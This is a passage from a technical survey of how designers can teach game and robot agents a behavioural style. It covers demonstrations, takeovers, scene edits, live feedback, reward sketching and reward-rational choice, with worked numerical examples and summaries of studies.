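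In 2021 Peng and colleagues developed a more stable version, the adversarial motion prior, for animated characters that move under simulated physics. Its discriminator evaluates how the body moves from one moment to the next, so it can learn from motion-capture recordings that contain poses but no control commands. The character receives one reward for doing its task, such as reaching a target, and another from the discriminator for moving like the recordings.

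Ahlberg, Sestini and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Personas for Games with Multimodal Adversarial Imitation Learning*, adapted the method to game agents at Electronic Arts, with a discriminator that sees states and actions. It learns to output a number D near 1 for the designer's recorded behaviour and near −1 for the agent's. The style reward is

r_style = max(0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²).

The agent's style reward is 1 when the discriminator confidently classifies the behaviour as the designer's, 0.75 when its output is neutral (D = 0), and 0 when it confidently classifies the behaviour as the agent's. Penalising the discriminator for abrupt changes in its output around the recorded behaviour makes training more stable. The agent's total reward is a weighted sum of the task and style rewards.

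Because the agent practises in the game, it encounters the results of its own errors and loses style reward when it behaves unlike the designer. This gives it an incentive to recover that a cloned agent lacks, but doesn't guarantee good behaviour in new situations. Sestini and colleagues cite a proof that in some settings adversarial imitation generalises no better than cloning.

Ahlberg and colleagues tested their method on styles that a player would recognise. In a racing game, people recorded about 10,000 decisions for each of two styles: careful driving, with sparing acceleration and little steering, and reckless driving, with full acceleration and zigzagging. In a city navigation game, they recorded about 20,000 decisions for each of three ways of reaching the goal: jumping, zigzagging and sidestepping. A single network learned all the styles of a game, with one discriminator per style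 and a numerical setting that controlled how much each discriminator's reward counted.

The team then ran the agent 30 times per setting and compared its action frequencies with those in the recordings. In the navigation game, the shared network matched the recordings about as well as separate networks trained on one style each. In the racing game, it did better than the separate networks on most measures. The dials could also blend styles that nobody had demonstrated together, though equal settings did not produce an equal mixture.

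These styles consist largely of pressing certain buttons more often, which a discriminator can easily detect and a researcher can count. No player or designer judged whether the reckless driver looked reckless. A style that depends on strategy may be harder to capture. *Mirror Mode in Fire Emblem* (2025) used imitation and reinforcement learning to train enemies in a turn-based strategy game to copy a player's tactics. The enemies reproduced defensive behaviour better than attacks. Players were somewhat more satisfied with these enemies than with the standard ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

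### What a recording contains besides the style

A recording constrains the agent at every moment it covers, including moments the designer doesn't care about. Suppose the designer steers through the middle of the gap, pauses to check the map and then slightly overshoots the goal. Cloning copies the pause and the overshoot along with the central route, and a discriminator rewards all three. Demonstrations are therefore good for specifying new behaviour but poor for changing a single trait.

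Several recordings can reduce the confusion if they share only the intended trait. The designer could take the central route quickly in one run and slowly in another, and approach the gap from both sides. With both speeds included, nothing in the data would lead a discriminator to reward one pace over another. But the designer has to think of the unwanted traits in advance, which is hard when they are habits the designer doesn't notice.

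The designer's skill also limits what they can demonstrate. A person who can't drive fast without hitting barriers can't demonstrate fast, precise driving. In games, the designer can often reload a saved state after a mistake or record in slow motion. These options don't help much with the six-legged creature, whose legs have no counterpart on the controller.

### People may not want the style they demonstrate

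Even a skilled demonstrator may record the wrong style without realising it. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) invited 15 university students to a driving simulator twice. In the first session, the students drove a 9.6-mile course with 14 traffic situations. In the second, they rode as passengers through some of the same situations in four styles: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another participant's and their own. The researchers did not tell the students that their own driving was included, and changed the scenery and smoothed out jerky steering so that they would not recognise it.

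The team scored how defensive each style was from measurements such as following distance and speed at junctions. The styles that participants liked best were significantly more defensive than their own driving. Depending on the situation, 80% to 93% of them preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% misidentified their own style. The defensiveness of the style they preferred correlated strongly with that of the style they thought was their own (0.86). The correlation between the style they thought was their own and their actual driving was much weaker (0.40).

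Not every participant preferred caution. Nine of the 15 preferred another style to their own in at least one situation. The difference was statistically clear in only two of the four test situations. When a slow car ahead forced a lane change, several participants had driven more defensively than the prepared defensive style. One of them, watching their own driving as a passenger, complained that the car left a lot of room, "more than I would have probably".

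In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) later used a more realistic simulator, with a full car cabin on a moving platform. Ten of the 42 participants had to stop because of motion sickness. The other 32 steered along a winding country road in dry weather and in rain while the simulator controlled the speed. They then rode along the same road as passengers, without knowing that one of the styles was a replay of their own steering.

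Participants rated the comfort of the replay of their own driving at 7.1 out of 10 on average. A passive style, which took curves gently and moved aside for oncoming trucks, scored 8.4. A car that kept to the middle of its lane scored 7.9, and a sporty style scored 5.8. Only 18% clearly recognised the replay as their own driving, while 59% saw a partial resemblance and 23% saw none. Half had never used a driving simulator before, so the replay probably contained clumsy corrections that the computer-controlled styles did not. Its lower rating may therefore reflect limited skill as well as a taste for gentler driving. Haselberger and colleagues also note that some earlier studies found people do prefer their own style.

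One remedy is to start from the demonstrated style and then adjust it. In *MAVERIC*, Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) recorded 30 people driving on a simulated highway and trained a network to represent each person's style as three numbers. Training also linked these numbers to the drivers' answers to a questionnaire about aggressive driving, so that moving the numbers in one direction made the style more aggressive. The researchers could then record a new driver for one session, copy the style and shift it either way along that direction. Another 24 people tried the results and rated the shifted versions as more aggressive or more cautious than the copy, as intended. More than a fifth preferred the more aggressive version to the copy, and more than a quarter preferred the more cautious one, so no single correction would have suited everyone.

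These studies involved passengers, who may prefer caution because they don't control the car. A game designer doesn't ride inside the character, so the gap may be smaller or reversed. But the designer also goes from playing the character to watching it, and a guard that felt cautious to play may look reckless to the player sneaking past. The designer could easily check for this before training by watching the recording from the player's viewpoint, and could also correct the trained agent afterwards by comparing clips.

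### How the control device changes the demonstration

The device the designer uses also affects the recording. In *How to Train Your Robots?*, Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025) compared three ways of showing a robot arm what to do: pushing the arm by hand, moving a virtual-reality controller, and using a spacemouse, a small desktop device that sets the direction and speed of movement. One person recorded 100 demonstrations of each of three tasks with each method, and the researchers trained a separate policy on each set.

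Pushing the arm by hand gave the best policies for opening a drawer and turning over a glass. It worked poorly for pressing the pump of a sanitiser bottle, because the recording contained the arm's positions but not the force of the push. For the drawer and the glass, hand-guided recordings were also more consistent, with similar actions in similar states, while recordings from the remote devices covered a wider range of states. Consistency makes a policy easier to learn and variety gives it more examples of how to recover, which may explain why mixing the two kinds of recording worked best. For the glass, training on 100 mixed demonstrations led to success in 75% of trials, compared with 70% for 100 hand-guided ones.

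The best way to give a demonstration depends on the task. Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Teach Robots?*, asked eight people to demonstrate three tasks by pushing a robot arm, using a joystick or making hand gestures. The robot then replayed the 168 recordings, without any learning in between. The joystick was the most reliable for picking up a peg, with 99% of replays succeeding, against 88% for pushing the arm. Pushing the arm was the most reliable for touching a small target with a probe (83%, against 80% for the joystick and 72% for gestures) and for wrapping a cable (58%, against 53% and 49%). Wrapping the cable took about 24 seconds when pushing the arm and more than a minute with either of the other methods.

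For style, the shape of the movements matters more than these success rates. People using the joystick tended to break a movement into separate segments, and their gestures became unsteady when they had to turn the gripper precisely. An algorithm can't distinguish these effects of the device from intended style. If a designer steers the navigation agent with four arrow keys, a diagonal walk through the gap becomes a staircase, and a discriminator will reward staircases. An analogue stick would avoid this fault. Designers should record with a device that makes the intended movement easy, even if players use a different one.

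### Taking over partway through a run

Much of a whole demonstration covers situations that the agent may already handle well. In a takeover, the designer watches the agent, takes control when something goes wrong and then gives it back. The new recording therefore starts in a state that the agent reached through its own mistake, as DAgger's corrections do. For example, a takeover that starts beside the wall shows the agent how to get away from it. In the example of 300 decisions, enough such recordings could reduce the average number made off the route from 206 towards 14.

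The timing of a takeover is also informative. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, November 2026) showed how to turn both the timing and the correction into preferences. The takeover divides a run into what the agent did before it, what the agent was about to do and what the person did instead. The correction gives one set of preferences, since the person's path was presumably better than the path it replaced. The method compares the two paths at 30 matching points.

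The timing gives another set. One version of the method assumes that the agent's behaviour became steadily worse until the person stepped in, so that each moment was better than the next. Suppose the navigation agent drifts towards a wall, at distances of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3 metres, and the designer takes over at 0.2. The method then prefers 1.0 to 0.6, 0.6 to 0.3 and so on. Another version allows the behaviour to improve up to some peak and get worse only after it. In either version, a network learns a value V for each state from the preferences, with

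P(a preferred to b) = Φ((V(a) − V(b)) / σ).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape much like the Bradley-Terry formula, and σ sets how much noise to expect in people's behaviour.

Wang tested this on 876 corrections by 120 people who had supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. Preferences from the corrections were best for inferring where the person wanted the object to go, and comparing the paths point by point worked much better than comparing them as wholes. Preferences from the timing were best for predicting when the person would take over. Assuming a steady decline, the predictions were off by 0.94 seconds on average, compared with 1.18 seconds for preferences from the corrections alone. Combining the two kinds worked well on both tests, including with people whose corrections were not in the training data.

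The researchers have not yet used these values to train a robot, and they tested where an object should go, not how the arm should move. The method would be attractive for style because it doesn't treat the correction as ideal behaviour. A designer who takes over 20 centimetres from a wall may have to swerve sharply. A cloned agent would learn to swerve, while an agent trained on the preference would learn only that swerving was better than scraping the wall. The assumption about timing is more likely to fail. A designer may take over late after looking away for a few seconds, or early because they expect trouble, perhaps while the agent is still behaving well.

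Games have an advantage over robots in collecting this kind of data. The algorithm needs data on what the agent would have done without the takeover, and a game can reload the moment it began and let the agent continue. The designer could then watch both versions and confirm that the correction was an improvement.

### Changing the scene instead of the movement

A takeover still changes many things at once. When a person pulls a robot arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from the edge of the table, takes a longer path and changes its posture. In October 2026, *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato) proposed leaving the robot's movement as it is and letting the person rearrange the scene until the movement becomes acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, neither the robot's speed nor its posture can explain why the movement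 became acceptable.

In one of their tests, a cup stood next to a laptop, and the robot needed to avoid only the laptop. When the training data came from moving the robot, every model learned to avoid the area around both objects. When it came from moving the laptop, a model built around the robot's position relative to each object learned nearly the right rule. More flexible models, which had to learn such relations, avoided too wide an area. The researchers made all these corrections themselves and have not yet studied how other people would choose between moving the robot and moving the scene.

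Game designers already have the tools for this, since level editors let them move walls and objects freely. For the agent that scrapes along the wall, the designer could replay the faulty run and drag the wall back until the run looked right. The agent's speed is the same before and after, so the algorithm can't learn slowness as the desired trait, as it could when the designer compared clips. But edits like this can't express every preference, such as wanting the agent to move less jerkily.

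### Steering with learned skills

Some behaviour is too difficult for the designer to perform with the ordinary controls. In Lunar Lander, the player has to tilt the spacecraft to move sideways, and tilting it slightly too far makes it unstable. Rahtz and colleagues built an interface that lets the user steer instead by choosing between video previews of four trained skills: steadying the descent, drifting left, drifting right and dropping with the engines off.

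With these controls, about 80% of the user's demonstrations ended in a successful landing. Agents trained on only eight demonstrated episodes did even better, which was possible because they did not simply copy the demonstrations. Picking one of four videos also means rejecting the other three, and the algorithm learned a reward from these comparisons. In early experiments, agents trained by cloning the demonstrations often did much worse than the demonstrations. Combining cloning with the comparisons also did worse than using the comparisons alone, which surprised the team.

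A designer could build a style in the same way. With skills for creeping, peeking round a corner and dashing across open ground, the designer could direct a stealthy character by choosing what it does next, without needing the reflexes to play it well. The previews would also show the effect of each choice before the designer commits to it. However, nobody has tested the interface on style, and the designer could use only the skills the character already has. Adding another, such as strolling, would require more training.

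## Labelling individual states

A state annotation marks a single moment, such as half a second of scraping in an otherwise good run, whereas a demonstration or a comparison covers a stretch of behaviour, and the algorithm has to infer which part mattered. Microsoft Research didn't build this option, so the evidence comes from robots and simple games, where researchers mostly taught tasks rather than styles.

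### What "good" can mean

A designer who labels a moment "good" may be describing the moment itself, in which case the label is a reward. The designer may instead mean that the run is going well from here. That makes the label a value, the total reward the agent can expect from this state if it carries on as usual. Or the designer may mean that the agent has just done something better than it usually does here, which is an advantage. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, define the advantage of action a in state s as

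A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

V(s) is the value of state s, and Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in that state and then follows its usual policy.

Suppose the designer's true style reward is −1 for each second beside a wall and 0 elsewhere. The agent is touching a wall that continues for four more seconds, and it usually scrapes along to the end, so V is −4. This time it turns away, and it will be in the open from the next second on. The reward for the current second is still −1, and Q is also −1 because no more scraping follows. The advantage of turning away is therefore −1 − (−4), or +3. A designer could reasonably score this moment −1, −4 or +3.

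If the algorithm assumes the wrong meaning, the agent learns the wrong behaviour:

- The designer gives rewards, and the algorithm treats them as verdicts on actions. Turning away scores −1, but so does staying at the wall, so the agent has no reason to turn away.
- The designer gives values, and the algorithm adds them up as rewards. Staying at the wall scores −4 − 3 − 2 − 1 = −10, and turning away scores −4. The gap is 6 points, although the designer's true rewards differ by only 3. If the task costs one point per second, the agent will accept a detour of up to six extra seconds instead of three.
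- The designer gives advantages, and the algorithm treats them as rewards to collect. The agent can touch the wall and turn away again every two seconds, which earns 3 points and costs 2 in lost time. It gains a point per round and never goes to the goal.

The designer could break this last loop by giving each return to the wall its full advantage of −4, but would have to notice every return. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents fell into such loops when algorithms treated human feedback as reward.

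*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) compares algorithms under three kinds of label on a simple 10-by-10 grid. TAMER, an algorithm described below, learned well from labels that showed whether each action was the one the trainer wanted. It did badly with rewards and had difficulty with advantages, although the team notes that it had coped with advantages in earlier experiments. Two other algorithms did well with all three kinds. The right algorithm can therefore make the kind of label matter less, at least on a small map with consistent labels.

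People's feedback seems to resemble advantages. MacGlashan and colleagues asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden squares. Participants rated every step from −50 to +50. They first saw the dog complete the course twice in the same way, which was bad, acceptable or good depending on the group. The dog then took the acceptable route, which avoided the forbidden squares but wasn't the shortest. People who had seen a bad dog gave the first step of that route an average of +9.8, compared with −18.3 from those who had seen an acceptable dog and −10.8 from those who had seen a good one.

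Designers may judge in the same way, so an annotation tool should show them an explicit question, either "Does this moment have the style?" to collect rewards or "Was that an improvement?" to collect advantages.

### Approving and disapproving live

Knox and Stone introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) in 2008. A trainer watches the agent act and presses a button to approve or disapprove. The algorithm learns to predict the trainer's label for each action in each state, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted label. TAMER doesn't add up future labels, because the trainer's label is meant to reflect the action's consequences already.

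*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to learn from screen images. Nine people trained agents to play the Atari game Bowling, each giving about 1,000 labels in 15 minutes. On average the agents overtook their trainers after seven minutes, and six of the nine finished with better scores than their trainers. A designer could therefore approve of behaviour they don't have the skill to demonstrate.

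However, live labels are imprecisely timed. Bowling trainers tended to wait for the pins to fall, two to four seconds after the action that mattered. The algorithm therefore applied each label equally to every frame from 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier, or 76 frames at the game's 20 frames per second. Agents trained with a shorter assumed delay performed worse. The navigation agent finishes its scraping route in 10 seconds, so a label spread this widely would cover more than a third of the run. The designer would then lose the precision that makes annotation attractive.

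The right delay also varies. MacGlashan and colleagues used 0.2 seconds for a robot, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) reports that just over one second worked for a different task and different trainers. Designers can avoid the problem by labelling a recording they can pause.

MacGlashan and colleagues built their own algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), to treat labels as advantages. When the trainer gives feedback f for an action, COACH changes the policy's weights θ by

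Δθ = α · f · ∇ log π_θ(a | s),

where α sets the size of the change. The gradient, ∇ log π, is the direction that makes the action more likely, so praise makes it more likely in similar states and criticism makes it less likely.

Treating labels as advantages lets the trainer stop praising behaviour that the agent has learned. In the wall example, if the agent turns away with probability p, the value of the state is −4 + 3p and the advantage of turning away is 3(1 − p). This advantage falls from 3 when the agent never turns away to 1.5 when it does so half the time and 0 when it always does. Treating labels as advantages also suits a trainer whose standards rise. If edging away slowly means two seconds of scraping, its advantage is +2 while the agent still scrapes the whole wall, but −1 after the agent has learned to turn away immediately.

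One of the researchers used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, each in less than two minutes, including hiding from a ball and moving back and forth between the ball and a cylinder. TAMER learned only the three simplest and tended to forget them. In one test of TAMER, the trainer praised the robot many times for staying still near the ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot stayed still, but after the trainer praised it once for this, it drove forward. The earlier praise had added up to a high predicted score for staying, and praising the robot only once lowered that score below the one for moving. With COACH, any praise for staying would have strengthened that behaviour. The trainer was an expert who knew how both algorithms worked, so these results don't show how well a designer would do.

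Researchers have since collected much denser feedback from people without such expertise. In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), 50 people scored agents continuously by hovering a mouse over a scale. The algorithm added these scores to the task reward, and a second network learned to imitate each person's scoring so that training could continue after they had left. With ten minutes of feedback, the agents' success rate was up to 30% higher than without it.

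Ji and Chen (*Pref-GUIDE*, 2025) reanalysed those recordings and found that the same person often gave very different scores to similar behaviour. They suggest that trainers reward exploration early on and later expect progress, although lapses of attention would also make the scores inconsistent. Their method only compares scores given within the same five seconds, when the person's standards have had little time to change. Each five-second window contains 10 scores and therefore 45 pairs, and a difference of less than 5% of the scale counts as a tie. If the window moves forward one score at a time, ten minutes of feedback yields nearly 11,000 different pairs, but these reuse the same scores and so are not that many separate judgements.

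When the person's feedback was good, agents trained on these comparisons did better than agents trained on the raw scores. Combining all the trainers' reward models by vote was more robust, and on the harder tasks it beat a reward written by experts. But a vote suits a task with a shared goal better than a style, because a designer with a particular idea of stealth wants the agent to follow that idea rather than the average of 50 people's ideas.

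### Drawing a curve over a recording

*Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) describes reward sketching, in which a person moves back and forth through a recording and draws a curve below it. The height of the curve shows how close the robot is to completing its task at each moment. One person can label hundreds of frames per minute this way.

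Annotators sketched rewards for 894 recordings of lifting a block, 1,201 of stacking blocks and 585 of lifting a cloth, most of them 20 seconds long. A reward model trained on the sketches then scored all the team's recordings, including those made for other tasks. Agents trained on these scored recordings, without practising on the robot, succeeded in 80% of trials at lifting a block, 60% at stacking and 74% at lifting the cloth under normal conditions. A game studio could score old playtests for a new style the same way, since the designer would have to sketch only a small share of them.

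Different people agreed about which moments in a recording were better, but not about how high to draw the curve. The reward model therefore learned mainly from the order of moments within each recording. If the sketch puts frame a more than 0.2 above frame b, the loss is

max(0, r(b) − r(a) + 0.1),

where r is the predicted reward. Suppose the model predicts 0.50 for frame a and 0.45 for frame b. The loss is 0.05, and training pushes the predictions apart until the gap reaches 0.1. If a designer is in a generous mood and draws every curve a little higher, the loss doesn't change. The team also trained the model to recognise which moments counted as success.

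The first reward models often gave high scores to unwanted behaviour. The team corrected this by sketching recordings of the mistakes and retraining, usually for two or three rounds. In a separate experiment, a person sketched while a robot learned to insert a USB key. The robot started with 100 sketched demonstrations and passed an 80% success rate within eight hours, during which the person added about 65 sketches.

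These curves measured progress towards a goal, but a designer specifying a style would have to draw how well each moment fits that style. Otherwise the curve may rise simply because the agent is getting closer to the finish. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a related problem. People were asked to draw higher curves as an agent got closer to an apple it was supposed to eat. An agent maximising that reward would stand next to the apple without eating it, because eating the apple ends the reward. The team had to add a hand-written bonus for eating it.

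### Labelling situations the agent has not reached

All the labels so far depend on behaviour that somebody has recorded or is watching. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes ReQueST, short for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization, which generates hypothetical behaviour for a person to label. The algorithm first learns a model of how the environment responds to actions from recordings, then uses it to create new trajectories. The person labels each step "good", "neutral" or "unsafe". Several networks learn to predict the probability of each label, and each label has a fixed reward. If "good" is worth 1, "neutral" 0 and "unsafe" −1, a step with predicted probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50% gets a reward of −0.3.

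ReQueST searches for a trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J measures how useful the trajectory would be to label, p measures how realistic it is, and λ sets the balance between the two. The algorithm uses four versions of J. They favour trajectories on which the networks disagree, those with the highest predicted reward, those with the lowest, and those least like anything the person has labelled. High predicted rewards are useful because they bring out mistakes that an agent would exploit. If the reward model wrongly favours spinning on the spot, the designer sees a spinning agent and can reject it before training one.

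In one test, the agent practised in one corner of a map and then started from the opposite corner, near a trap. Methods that collected labels only on real practice runs got none near the trap. Their agents never reached the goal in the test, and 75% of their runs ended in the trap. With ReQueST, the agent learned to avoid the trap completely. ReQueST also beat these methods in a car-racing game. Unrealistic trajectories were essential on the map, where they let the algorithm collect labels near the trap, but realistic ones worked best in the racing game. A program supplied the labels in both tests.

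Rahtz and colleagues tested ReQueST with real people in a three-dimensional world, using sketches instead of the labels "good", "neutral" and "unsafe". People spent ten hours drawing 700 sketches, but performance stopped improving after about 250, which would take three to four hours at the same pace. The agent trained on sketches ate an average of two of the three apples, while one trained on labels ate barely one. The agent ate an apple in only about 10 of the first 500 generated runs, so "good" labels were very rare, whereas a sketch gave some information about every frame leading up to that point. A designer who wants a rare gesture, such as a glance over the shoulder, would have the same problem if they labelled only the moments when it happens.

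The team also needed 160 hours of human play to train its model of the world, because the method is meant for places where practice is dangerous. A game studio can use the game itself instead of a learned model. The designer could place the agent in a doorway, facing either way, and label the scene even if the agent has never stopped there. This partly removes the main limit of comparisons, which is that the designer can judge only what the agent already does. But the label doesn't show the agent how to get to the doorway, so the agent still has to learn that in training.

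### Labelling features and groups of states

A designer may want to label a property of many states at once. In *RLHF-Blender*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023) distinguish feedback on instances, such as one particular state, from feedback on features, such as the distance to the nearest wall. Their interface for studying human feedback includes "descriptive feedback", in which people highlight important features or specify a desirable goal state. Metz and colleagues suggest using this feedback as a constraint, for example so that a desirable feature raises the predicted reward.

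Marking features as relevant or irrelevant could resolve the confusion between distance and slowness in the comparisons. If the designer marks distance from the wall as relevant and speed as irrelevant, the reward model can ignore speed even when the two always change together in the clips. But the designer has to know which features matter, which is easier for a stealthy character ("crouching", "in shadow") than for a boisterous one.

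A tool could also group similar frames so that the designer can look at a few examples from each group and give the whole group one label. But the algorithm may group frames by something the designer doesn't care about. If it groups them by position, frames of a guard watching a door and frames of a guard facing away from it end up together, and one label can't be right for both. The designer therefore needs a way to split a group.

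### How much labelling one clip takes

A 30-second clip at 10 frames per second contains 300 states. The table estimates the work of labelling it in different ways, assuming three seconds per separate label. This is at the low end of the time contractors took to compare two clips in Christiano and colleagues' study.

| Procedure | Labels or marks | Designer's time |
|---|---|---|
| Label every frame separately | 300 | 15 minutes |
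| Sketch at 200 frames per minute, a cautious reading of Cabi and colleagues' "hundreds" | 300 | 1.5 minutes |
| Sketch at the pace Rahtz and colleagues report, 50 frames in 90 seconds | 300 | 9 minutes |
| Approve or disapprove live, at the rate in Warnell and colleagues | about 33 | 30 seconds |
| Watch once and mark the start and end of three spells of scraping | 6 | 48 seconds |
| Label only the 15 frames on which several reward models disagree most | 15 | 45 seconds |

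Sketching could save a designer from 40% to 90% of the time, depending on whose pace the designer matches. The robot videos showed steady progress towards one goal, which may be easier to sketch than closeness to an apple or a change in style.

Sparse marks save more labelling effort when the faults are few and, like scraping, have a clear start and end. The tool must distinguish unmarked frames that the designer has approved from those the designer has not looked at. Marking the end of the reviewed section would be enough to do this.

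The last row's figure of 15 frames is an assumption, and it depends on choosing the frames well. Reddy and colleagues did find that fewer labels were needed with trajectories chosen by ReQueST than with randomly generated ones. Much of the saving is possible because neighbouring frames are alike. At one metre per second, an agent moves only 10 centimetres between frames, so labelling both adds little. However, a designer may also need to see the preceding second of footage to label a frame, which would make labelling slower.

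### What a single moment can't show

Annotation gives the designer the most precise control when the fault occurs at a particular place and time. The designer can mark the scraping without also judging the agent's speed, its route or the pause near the goal. If the reward model's inputs include both speed and position, it may still associate the label with speed instead of position. The designer can correct this by labelling a fast frame and a slow frame at the same distance from the wall, without waiting for the algorithm to select them.

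Some styles exist only over time, and the reward model needs some memory to capture them even when it learns from comparisons. With single frames, the designer can't see such a style either, because a guard who has just paused at a corner looks the same as one who has been stuck there for a minute. Cabi and colleagues warn that sketching would be hard for tasks in which variable speed matters or that repeat in cycles, as walking does. Rahtz and colleagues, who used separate labels instead of sketches, had to give the reward model five frames at a time for it to recognise that an agent had eaten an apple, because the only sign was that an apple visible in one frame had vanished from the next.

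Five frames cover half a second at 10 frames per second, so a two-second hesitation would need about 20. A patrol that stops every ten seconds would need more than 100, but an engineer can often replace these frames with a single number. If the state includes the seconds since the guard last stopped, the designer can label a stop after ten seconds as good and a stop after two as bad. The policy needs this number as an input too, or the agent can't tell when to stop. This works well for rhythms that somebody has identified in advance, but the designer will need an engineer's help for each new one.

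The designer can instead judge longer pieces of behaviour. Kharyal and colleagues had people rate whole trajectories, and participants often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar task scores. Such ratings can reflect pacing as well as position, but they don't show where in the trajectory the pacing went wrong. A designer could rate the whole trajectory for pacing and also label individual states for faults such as scraping.

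Variety is even harder to label, because a complete run may not show it. Suppose the designer wants a guard to vary its choice among three patrol routes. An agent that takes the first route every night still looks good in every frame. The designer can see the fault only by watching several runs, and the reward model can detect it only if the state records which routes the guard took before. With that record, the designer could label the same turn as good on the first night and bad on the third consecutive night.

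Labels also depend on when the designer gives them. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, treat feedback as depending on the interface, the agent and the person's state, including tiredness and knowledge. A tool should therefore store the date and agent version with each label. It could also begin each session by asking the designer to rescore ten frames from the last one. If their average score falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the designer has become stricter. If the change was unintentional, the tool can add 0.2 to the new scores, but if the designer now wants more of the style, it should keep the new scores and ask the designer to relabel the old frames that matter most.

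## How much each kind of input tells the agent

Different kinds of input can be compared by how many possible style rewards each input rules out. This is fairer than comparing the number of inputs, because an algorithm may learn more from fifty comparisons than from fifty labelled states, or the reverse. The measure ignores the designer's effort, since a demonstration lasting several minutes and a three-second choice between clips each count as one input.

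### Every input as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe a model that covers most of the methods. The person chooses from a set of options, and the algorithm assumes that the choice nearly maximises the reward the person has in mind. In a comparison, the options are the two clips on the screen. In a demonstration, they are all the trajectories the person could have produced, although nobody lists them. Some inputs aren't trajectories, so the algorithm first translates them into trajectories, a step called grounding. When somebody switches a robot off, for example, the options are to let it carry on or to have it stand still from that moment.

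The probability of choosing option c is

P(c) = e^βr(c) / Σ e^βr(c′),

where r(c) is the reward of the trajectory that c stands for, the sum runs over all the options, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best one. With two clips and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. If β is very large, the person practically always picks the best option, and each choice becomes a set of inequalities: r(chosen) ≥ r(c′) for every other option c′.

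Suppose a designer wants a cautious agent that keeps away from walls and moves slowly. The style reward for a route is w_d × (average distance from the nearest wall) + w_s × (average speed), and the designer's true weights are w_d = 1 and w_s = −1. The agent must reach the goal in exactly 10 seconds, so longer routes require higher speeds.

| Route | Distance from wall (m) | Speed (m/s) | True style reward |
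|---|---|---|---|
| Along the wall | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| Through the middle | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| Wide detour | 1.0 | 1.6 | −0.6 |

The algorithm is given the distances and speeds but not the weights. Doubling both weights wouldn't change the order of the routes, so only their ratio and signs matter here. Together these determine the direction of the vector (w_d, w_s), which could be anywhere in a full circle, and each input rules out some of the 360 degrees.

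| Input | Inequalities | Directions left |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the middle route to the wall route | 0.6w_d + 0.2w_s ≥ 0 | 180° |
| Demonstrates the middle route | 0.6w_d + 0.2w_s ≥ 0 and −0.2w_d − 0.4w_s ≥ 0 | 45° |
| Stops the agent as it moves along the wall | −w_s ≥ 0 | 180° |

The demonstration leaves only a quarter as many directions as the comparison because it counts as a win over both other routes. Correcting the agent from the wall route to the middle one has the same effect as the comparison if the algorithm treats the correction only as an improvement. Stopping the agent beside the wall leaves it no farther from the wall than moving along it would, so the algorithm can learn only that the designer dislikes speed, even if the designer stopped the agent because of the wall.

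The demonstration's advantage depends on the designer having considered the detour. A designer with weights of 1 and −0.2 would like the detour best, but if they hadn't noticed it, they would demonstrate the middle route and the algorithm would rule out their true weights. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk for every input whose options are implicit. A lower β reduces the effect of the mistake, because the algorithm treats a demonstration as weaker evidence and rules nothing out completely. For a designer whose true weights are 1 and −1, the formula predicts a demonstration of the middle route 87% of the time if β is 10, but only 40% if β is 1.

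Praise and criticism also fit the model. Jeon and colleagues interpret praise as a choice of what the agent did over what the person expected, and criticism as the reverse. This agrees with MacGlashan and colleagues' finding that people judge an agent relative to its past behaviour. However, the expected behaviour may never have appeared on the screen, so the algorithm has to estimate it.

### Why the ranking changes with the number of inputs

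In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) used this model to compare demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. On a small grid map with two features, they measured what share of the possible weights still fitted the inputs. With five inputs of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest share, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops. With unlimited inputs, comparisons left the smallest share, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops.

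The three routes show why the order reverses. Demonstrating the middle route again leaves the same 45 degrees, because it is still the best route. But the designer can also compare the two losing routes. If the designer prefers the detour to the wall route, then 0.8w_d + 0.6w_s ≥ 0, which reduces the 45 degrees to 27. No demonstration from that starting point could provide this information, because a designer acting out the style would never demonstrate either losing route.

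Larian and colleagues prove a proposition of this kind for each of the other three inputs. Every inequality that a demonstration, correction or stop can produce is also the result of some comparison, so a complete set of comparisons rules out at least as much. It rules out strictly more if it includes an ordering that the other input doesn't already imply:

- Demonstrations don't order two trajectories that are both worse than the best.
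- Corrections don't order trajectories with different starting points.
- Stops compare a trajectory only with a halted version of itself, so they provide no information about features that never occur along it.

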